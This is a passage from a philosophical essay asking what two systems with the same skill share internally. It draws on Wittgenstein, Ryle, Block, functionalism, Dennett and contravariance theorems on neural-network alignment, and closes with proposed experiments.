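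In 1990 Ramsey, Stich and Garon objected that Lycan's view would let us say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. They thought the right account of reference must lie between these extremes. By 1991 Stich believed that no account was correct for such cases, so the claim that beliefs don't exist is probably neither true nor false. This removes the argument's most striking conclusion even if its claims about networks are all right, but it leaves open whether people who believe the same thing have anything in common inside.

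### Wittgenstein's seeds

Ludwig Wittgenstein considered a more radical possibility in remarks he dictated in 1947, which were later published in the collection *Zettel* and which Klagge quotes at length in *Wittgenstein on Non-Mediative Causality*. In section 608 of *Zettel*, Wittgenstein says he finds no supposition more natural than that no process in the brain corresponds to thinking. He assumes that when he speaks, his brain sends out impulses in an order that matches his words, but he asks why that order should continue further inwards rather than arise out of chaos.

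Wittgenstein imagines plants whose seeds always produce the same kind of plant as their parent, although "nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant which comes from it". You could predict what will grow only from the seed's history. In section 609, he concludes that physiologists may be unable to investigate some psychological phenomena. In section 610, he recognises a man he saw years ago and asks, "Why must a trace have been left behind?" He adds that if this upsets our idea of causality, it is time someone upset it.

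Two of Wittgenstein's seeds could be alike in every detail and still grow into different plants because they had different parents. Networks A and B differ from these seeds because training affects their answers only by changing their weights and constants. Network A has 73 of these numbers, and anyone who has them can calculate its answer to every sentence without knowing how it learned. A copy given the same numbers without training gives the same answers.

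The claim that shared knowledge has no common structure is therefore different from the claim that it has no structure at all. Without a common structure, two people can remember the same thing because of different arrangements in their brains, each of which fully explains what that person does. Quine's bushes have the same shape in this way, each held up by its own branches. If there were no structure at all, a person could remember something although nothing in the brain accounted for it, so two people with identical brains could remember different things. Evidence that networks or speakers differ inside can support only the first claim.

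Network A weakens one reason for expecting each memory to leave its own trace, because it can answer correctly about a fact without a separate record of that fact. But training still leaves a trace in the weights as a whole. Real seeds are even further from the case Wittgenstein described, since their DNA differs between species and biologists can use it to tell what will grow. He needed only an imaginable case, though, and a fact about real seeds can't show that his case is impossible.

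Scholars also disagree about whether Wittgenstein was making a claim about the brain. *A Gestalt-Model of Zettel 608* (2016) reports that most read the section as suggesting that thought might arise from chaos in the brain. It objects that he thought philosophers should not propose theories. On its reading, the chaos is the variety of human activities, and thought emerges from them somewhat as a figure emerges from a jumble of marks. *The 'Prejudice in favour of Psychophysical Parallelism'* takes him to be criticizing the idea that a physical or mental process in the head must connect one psychological event to another.

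Wittgenstein raises a more modest version of the thought in section 613, where he asks why a natural law should not connect a system's beginning and end states without covering the state in between. We can state such a law for Network A: a network trained on "Dogs have fur" by Ramsey and colleagues' procedure until it meets their standard will judge the sentence true. The law doesn't mention the weights, and it holds for networks whose weights are quite different. But in each network the weights produce the answer, and changing them enough would make the law fail.

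## What two systems with the same skill have in common

We say that two people have the same skill without knowing anything about their brains, just as we can say how a network trained on "Dogs have fur" will answer without mentioning its weights. If the brains or the weights differ, it is unclear what the two systems share besides our word for the skill. Gilbert Ryle thought they share tendencies to behave in certain ways. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor thought they share an inner state that different materials can embody. Daniel Dennett thought they share a pattern that no single part needs to encode. Some neuroscientists now argue that systems that solve the same hard task must also share inner structure.

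### Dispositions to behave

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) argued that an act can be intelligent even if the person doesn't first consider a rule for doing it. Considering a rule is itself something people can do well or badly, since they have to pick a relevant rule and apply it at the right moment. If doing this well required first considering another rule, nobody could ever start. So knowing how to do something can't, in general, consist in consulting truths about it.

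In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle says that part of what we mean when we call people good at chess, fishing or arguing is that they tend to do these things well. Such a tendency is a disposition, like the brittleness of glass. To call glass brittle is to say that it breaks easily, without identifying a hidden cause. Ryle writes that "to possess a dispositional property is not to be in a particular state". On this view, two chess players share a skill if both tend to play well, whatever happens in their heads. In *Volume Introduction*, Tanney rejects the common criticism that Ryle reduces skill to mechanical habit.

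In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines a machine that is disposed to converse sensibly but has no intelligence. Its programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After the person's next remark, it keeps only the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. To produce the sensible remarks, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.

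Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once, White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The man's brilliant moves are no evidence that he is good at chess.

Block claims that some ways of producing behaviour rule out intelligence, but he does not conclude that every intelligent system has to work as people do. If Martians talked, wrote and traded with us as equals, it would be chauvinist to call them unintelligent just because their minds process information differently.

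One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour of conversation contains 100 sentences, that gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. A smaller version stores only one reply to each thing the person might say, so the number of possibilities depends only on the person's 50 sentences. It would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) introduces a paper whose title states that no memorizing machine can pass such a test.

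Block replies that his machine, which looks up its answers in a table of complete conversations, only has to be logically possible, because behaviourists were trying to define intelligence. That reply works against a definition, but not against someone who treats behaviour as evidence of intelligence. If no such table can physically exist, then a system that copes with whatever people say to it for an hour must be doing something else.

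*Behaviorism and psychologism* answers Block differently, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. The machine's conversations run out after an hour. Block points out that people also stop eventually, because they die. But a person with unlimited memory and time could presumably go on talking, while the machine would still reach the end of its list. Block concedes this. However, to imagine giving a person more memory, we have to distinguish the memory from the mechanism that uses it, and that means describing the inside of the system, which Ryle's account was supposed to make unnecessary.

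### A state that different materials can embody

A functional state is defined by what causes it and what it causes, including its effects on other inner states. It is usually compared to a computer program, which can run on machines built from different parts. Putnam proposed in the 1960s that mental states are like this. If he was right, no type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state, because many kinds of physical state could do the same job. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. Describing states by the jobs they do also captures regularities that describing their materials would miss. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) gives the example of chess, which people can play on a board, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand. A piece counts as a pawn because of how it may move and where it starts.

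This account distinguishes Block's machine from a person even when they type the same words. When a person learns that a friend has moved to Paris, one lasting change in that person can affect many later remarks. The machine has a separate entry for each continuation of the conversation, and changing one entry doesn't change the others. Evans's speaker who understands 100 sentences from a list is organised like the machine.

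The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro object that many supposed cases of multiple realization involve differences that don't matter to the function. In Shapiro's example, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one that work the same way don't count as two ways of being a corkscrew, just as a red one and a blue one don't. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with a pair of wings are better candidates, because they pull the cork by different means.

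By this standard, much of the variety among trained networks doesn't count, because it doesn't explain how they get their answers. Two networks that differ only in the order of their units, or by a rotation of the residual stream, are like corkscrews of different colours. The sum network and the difference network for exclusive-or are more like a lever corkscrew and a winged one, because one adds its inputs and the other subtracts them.

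Shapiro poses a dilemma by asking what two devices that work by different means still have in common that is worth a scientific law. If we describe the two networks as "computing exclusive-or", they share only their answers to four inputs, which a lookup table also gives. If we describe them step by step, they share almost nothing. A functionalist can reply by looking for a description in between, like the one that covers both the clock and the pizza networks. But such descriptions don't always exist, and nobody can know in advance whether a given pair of systems has one.

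William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale gave a different argument against multiple realization. Neuroscientists divide the brain into areas partly by what the areas do, so two creatures that share a mental state may also share a brain state, despite physical differences. McGrath and Russin reply that extending this argument to artificial networks would mean abandoning anatomy altogether. "Prefrontal cortex" would then mean whatever does the prefrontal cortex's job, which could be made of silicon, so the brain state would itself be multiply realizable.

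They think deep learning changes the debate by offering real candidates for multiple realization, where philosophers had mostly relied on imagined robots and aliens. They think it also undermines a conclusion many people drew from the thesis, that psychologists can ignore how brains and networks are built. The shapes of chess pieces teach nothing about the rules to someone who already knows them, but someone working out the rules by watching could guess that the eight identical pieces in the front row all move alike. Researchers studying a trained network also have to work out its solution, because it developed during training and nobody wrote it down beforehand.

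McGrath and Russin admit that it would take much more work to show that a particular network realizes a human capacity. The evidence has to come from the network's inner states and their effects. Matching human performance isn't enough, for the reason Block gave.

### A pattern that no part encodes

A rule can accurately describe a system without appearing anywhere in it. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) quotes a passage in which Dennett recalls a program designer complaining about a rival's chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. The program represented many things explicitly, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

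Cummins describes two ways this could happen. The program might check moves by its weakest pieces first and move a stronger piece only if it found no acceptable move. If it scored moves partly by how aggressive they were, few early moves by weak pieces would score well, so it would soon reach the queen. Or it might fight for the centre with poor tactics, and good opponents would exploit them until only the queen could protect its knights. In that case the tendency would depend as much on the opponents as on the program.

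But Cummins denies that the program *thinks* it should bring its queen out. A belief can serve as a premise in reasoning and can change in response to evidence, and nothing in this program with that content does either. Even an explicit instruction to move the queen early would not be a belief if the program merely carried it out, any more than a rubber band believes it should stretch when someone pulls it.

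Dennett has a less demanding view of what it takes to have a belief. In *True Believers*, he contrasts two views. Having a belief may be like having a virus, which is a fact about the person's insides, or like having talent, which is a matter of interpretation. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he looks for a position between these. He starts from pictures made of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but if the dots form regular bars, a short rule and a list of exceptions are enough. He defines a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it.

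A pattern can therefore be real even if it is imperfect. If a quarter of the dots, chosen at random, have the wrong colour, the most compact code for the exceptions needs about 730 bits, so the rule still shortens the description. The saving and the pattern both disappear if half the dots are wrong. "Brings its queen out early" is a rule of this kind for describing chess games. Two programs share the pattern if the rule shortens the description of both programs' games, even if they have no code in common.

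Fodor thought that such a reliable pattern in behaviour needs a matching structure behind it. In his view, beliefs predict what people do because sentences in an inner language cause them to do it. Dennett answers by describing two programs that print bars. One draws perfect bars and then adds random errors. The other starts with loose clusters of dots, then repeatedly picks a small group and gives the whole group the colour of its majority. Sharp edges gradually appear, although no step contains an instruction to draw a bar. Someone looking closely can tell the two sets of pictures apart, but the same short rule describes both. The example shows that Fodor's explanation isn't the only possible one, but not which kind of process produces human behaviour.

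A more serious weakness is that patterns are easy to share. Block's machine has every conversational pattern Aunt Bertha has. Dennett also accepts that two observers could describe one person by different patterns, each with its own exceptions. Both could predict well over the long run while disagreeing about particular choices, and he thinks there might be no further fact about which description gives the person's real beliefs. Whether two systems share a pattern will similarly depend on how many exceptions we tolerate. Dennett would reply that the patterns are still real, since someone who bets on them, unlike someone who bets on astrology, will make money.

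### Structure that the task forces

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed in 2021 that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and so the more alike any two solutions will be. They call this the contravariance principle. One task counts as harder than another if everything that solves the first also solves the second. For example, far fewer networks can sort photographs of real scenes into a thousand categories than can tell a circle from a square on a grey background. Cao and Yamins use the principle to explain why networks trained to recognise objects come to resemble the visual areas of primate brains, even without being fitted to brain data during training.

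The difficulty of a task doesn't guarantee that two networks that can do it will be alike inside. Adding requirements can only remove solutions, but the remaining ones could still be very different. A network with spare units can also do a hard task in many ways, because the spare units can do almost anything. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) try to fill this gap with theorems about networks with few or no spare units.

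Two networks can be compared by the sum that each unit receives before it applies its activation function, either ReLU or softplus (a smooth version of ReLU). The networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a one-to-one affine transformation maps one network's sums exactly onto the other's. They are strongly aligned if each unit also has its own partner in the other network, with the same sum up to a constant factor. A rotation that mixes all the units preserves weak alignment but usually destroys strong alignment.

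A ReLU unit is "used" if the task's inputs make its sum positive in some cases and negative in others, and the next layer takes some notice of the result. Let *d* be the number of units in a layer of the first network, and *m* the smallest number of used units with which any network of that design could do the task to the required standard. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two such networks are weakly aligned at a layer and at the next one, then

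share of units with exact partners ≥ *m*/*d*.

If a layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80 of them, at least 80% have a matching unit in the other network. This is because a ReLU unit's response bends where its summed input crosses zero, and an affine transformation can't create or remove a bend. If affine transformations connect the two networks both before and after the ReLU step, the bends in one must line up with the bends in the other.

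Another theorem assumes alignment at only one late layer. If the earlier layers are minimal, which roughly means that no unit's contribution could be confused with that of other units, alignment spreads back through them one layer at a time. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. There are exceptions, but randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of being one.

Real networks never match exactly, so there is also an approximate version. Let *e* be the mismatch at the late layer, *L* the most by which a mismatch can grow at each step back, *k* the number of steps, and *θ* how closely two units must agree to count as partners, where 1 is perfect agreement. If *L* is the same at every step, then

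share of units with close partners ≥ 1 − *e*²*L*²ᵏ / ((1 − *θ*)²*d*).

If *d* is 100, *θ* is 0.9, *e* is 0.1 and *L* is 2, the formula guarantees partners for 96% of units one layer back, 84% two layers back, 36% three layers back and none four layers back. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated these constants for real networks, so nobody knows how many layers back the guarantee extends in practice.

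Alignment in this sense also allows units to respond differently to the same input, because the constant factor may be negative for ReLU units. This happens in the two three-unit ReLU networks described earlier, which agree for every input although no rule translates their hidden patterns. Each unit's sum in one network is exactly the negative of its partner's sum in the other, so the networks count as perfectly aligned, but after the ReLU step one unit is off whenever its partner is on. The theorems also don't fix how many copies of a unit each network has, so distances between hidden patterns can still differ.

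Some of the evidence fits the theory well. In image networks trained from different seeds, Thobani and co-workers found that the sums entering each layer were close to linearly aligned across networks. This alignment weakened after the ReLU step and recovered at the next set of sums. In recurrent networks, Huang and co-workers found that harder tasks made the activity of separate runs more similar but their weights less similar. A hard task may therefore determine what a network computes while leaving many of its weights free to vary.

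Language models are a harder case. Yamins and Nayebi expect units to match in a transformer's ordinary hidden layers, though not in its residual stream, and they suspect that real layers use a moderate or large share of their units. But Gurnee and co-workers found consistent counterparts for very few hidden-layer units in GPT-2 models. The models' outputs may differ too much for the guarantee to apply, or the layers may have many more spare units than Yamins and Nayebi suppose. Gurnee's group also matched units by correlating their activations, which could miss counterparts with opposite signs. Until someone finds out which of these explains the result, the theorems don't justify concluding that similar solutions to hard tasks are "mathematically inevitable" for the networks people train. Yamins and Nayebi restrict the claim to minimal solutions, and say researchers still have to check whether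 real brains and networks are minimal and whether training favours the exceptional weights.

### The same four cases

The table applies these accounts to four pairs: two AlphaZero runs; the two exclusive-or networks; a lookup table and a skilled speaker or player; and a pupil who has memorised the answers to a test and one who can solve new problems.

| Pair | Same dispositions? | Same functional state? | Same pattern? | Structure forced by the task? |
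|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AlphaZero runs | Yes for strong play, no for some openings | Unknown | Yes for piece values, no for the reply to the Ruy Lopez | Probably some, but nobody has compared the units |
| Two exclusive-or networks | Yes on the four inputs, no between them | Only in a very general sense | Yes on the four inputs | Very little |
| Lookup table and skilled system | Yes, within the table's limits | No | Yes, within the table's limits | No, because the table has unlimited room |
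| Pupil who memorised and pupil who can calculate | No | Almost certainly not | Only on the test questions | No, because the test is too easy |

All four accounts lead to the same conclusion about the pupils. Suppose the subject is adding two numbers from 10 to 99, which gives 8,100 possible questions. A pupil who has memorised the 20 answers on last year's paper is disposed to answer only those 20 questions, and Ryle wouldn't call that knowing how to add. A new paper with 20 random questions would reveal that this pupil can't add. It would even catch most pupils who had memorised 90% of the 8,100 answers, since each would have only about a 12% chance of getting all 20 right. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add was in the same position until it stopped relying on memorised answers.

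A pupil who had memorised all 8,100 answers would pass every such paper. Three-digit questions would separate the two pupils, unless the first had memorised those answers too. Each extension makes the test harder in Cao and Yamins's sense, and eventually a pupil with limited memory could not pass by memorising answers. The contravariance principle helps Ryle here, because in a system of limited size, a broad enough disposition is strong evidence about what goes on inside.

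Exclusive-or is at the other extreme, because its complete table has only four entries. There are no new cases to fail on, so memorising the answers is as good a way of computing the function as any other, and it would be odd to deny that the table has the skill. Our sense that lookup isn't skill seems to depend on tasks with far more cases than anyone could store. In chess, for example, a table with a good move for every position would need more than 10⁴⁰ entries.

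The exclusive-or task constrains the networks little, because its four isolated inputs don't determine where each unit's response bends. If the task covered the whole square of inputs, at most one of the networks could be right at the centre, so the two would no longer both solve it.

### Which disagreements an experiment could settle

People who disagree about Block's machine all know what it would type and how it would choose its words. They disagree about whether to call this intelligence, and no experiment could settle that. Nor could an experiment settle which of Dennett's two observers is right, if both predict equally well and neither can improve. Someone could look inside the person's brain and predict the next choice better than either observer, but that would replace their descriptions without showing which one had been right.

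Whether two AlphaZero runs share a functional state is a factual question once someone specifies the state. Researchers could look in both networks for a record that the queen is under attack, for example, and alter it in the same chess positions. If this made the same moves less likely and changed the same later calculations in both networks, the runs would share that state at that level of description. If the moves changed in the same way but the later calculations did not, the runs would share a disposition but produce it differently.

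An experiment could also test why the program brings its queen out early. If the queen stayed at home once the program no longer rewarded aggression, that would support Cummins's first explanation. Another test would be to have the program play opponents who leave its knights alone. If the habit disappeared only against those opponents, it would come from the program's encounters with strong opponents, and two programs could share it without sharing any inner state about the queen.

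The claim about forced structure is the easiest to test. Researchers could train networks on progressively harder tasks, with many seeds for each. They could then narrow the layers until training began to fail, which would show roughly how many units each task needs. Yamins and Nayebi suggest narrowing and pruning layers for this purpose. If the share of matching units rose as the spare units disappeared, the theorems would describe something that happens in ordinary training. If narrow networks with nearly identical outputs still had few matching units, then either training leads to the exceptional weights more often than chance would, or small mismatches in the output grow too fast for the guarantee to be much use.
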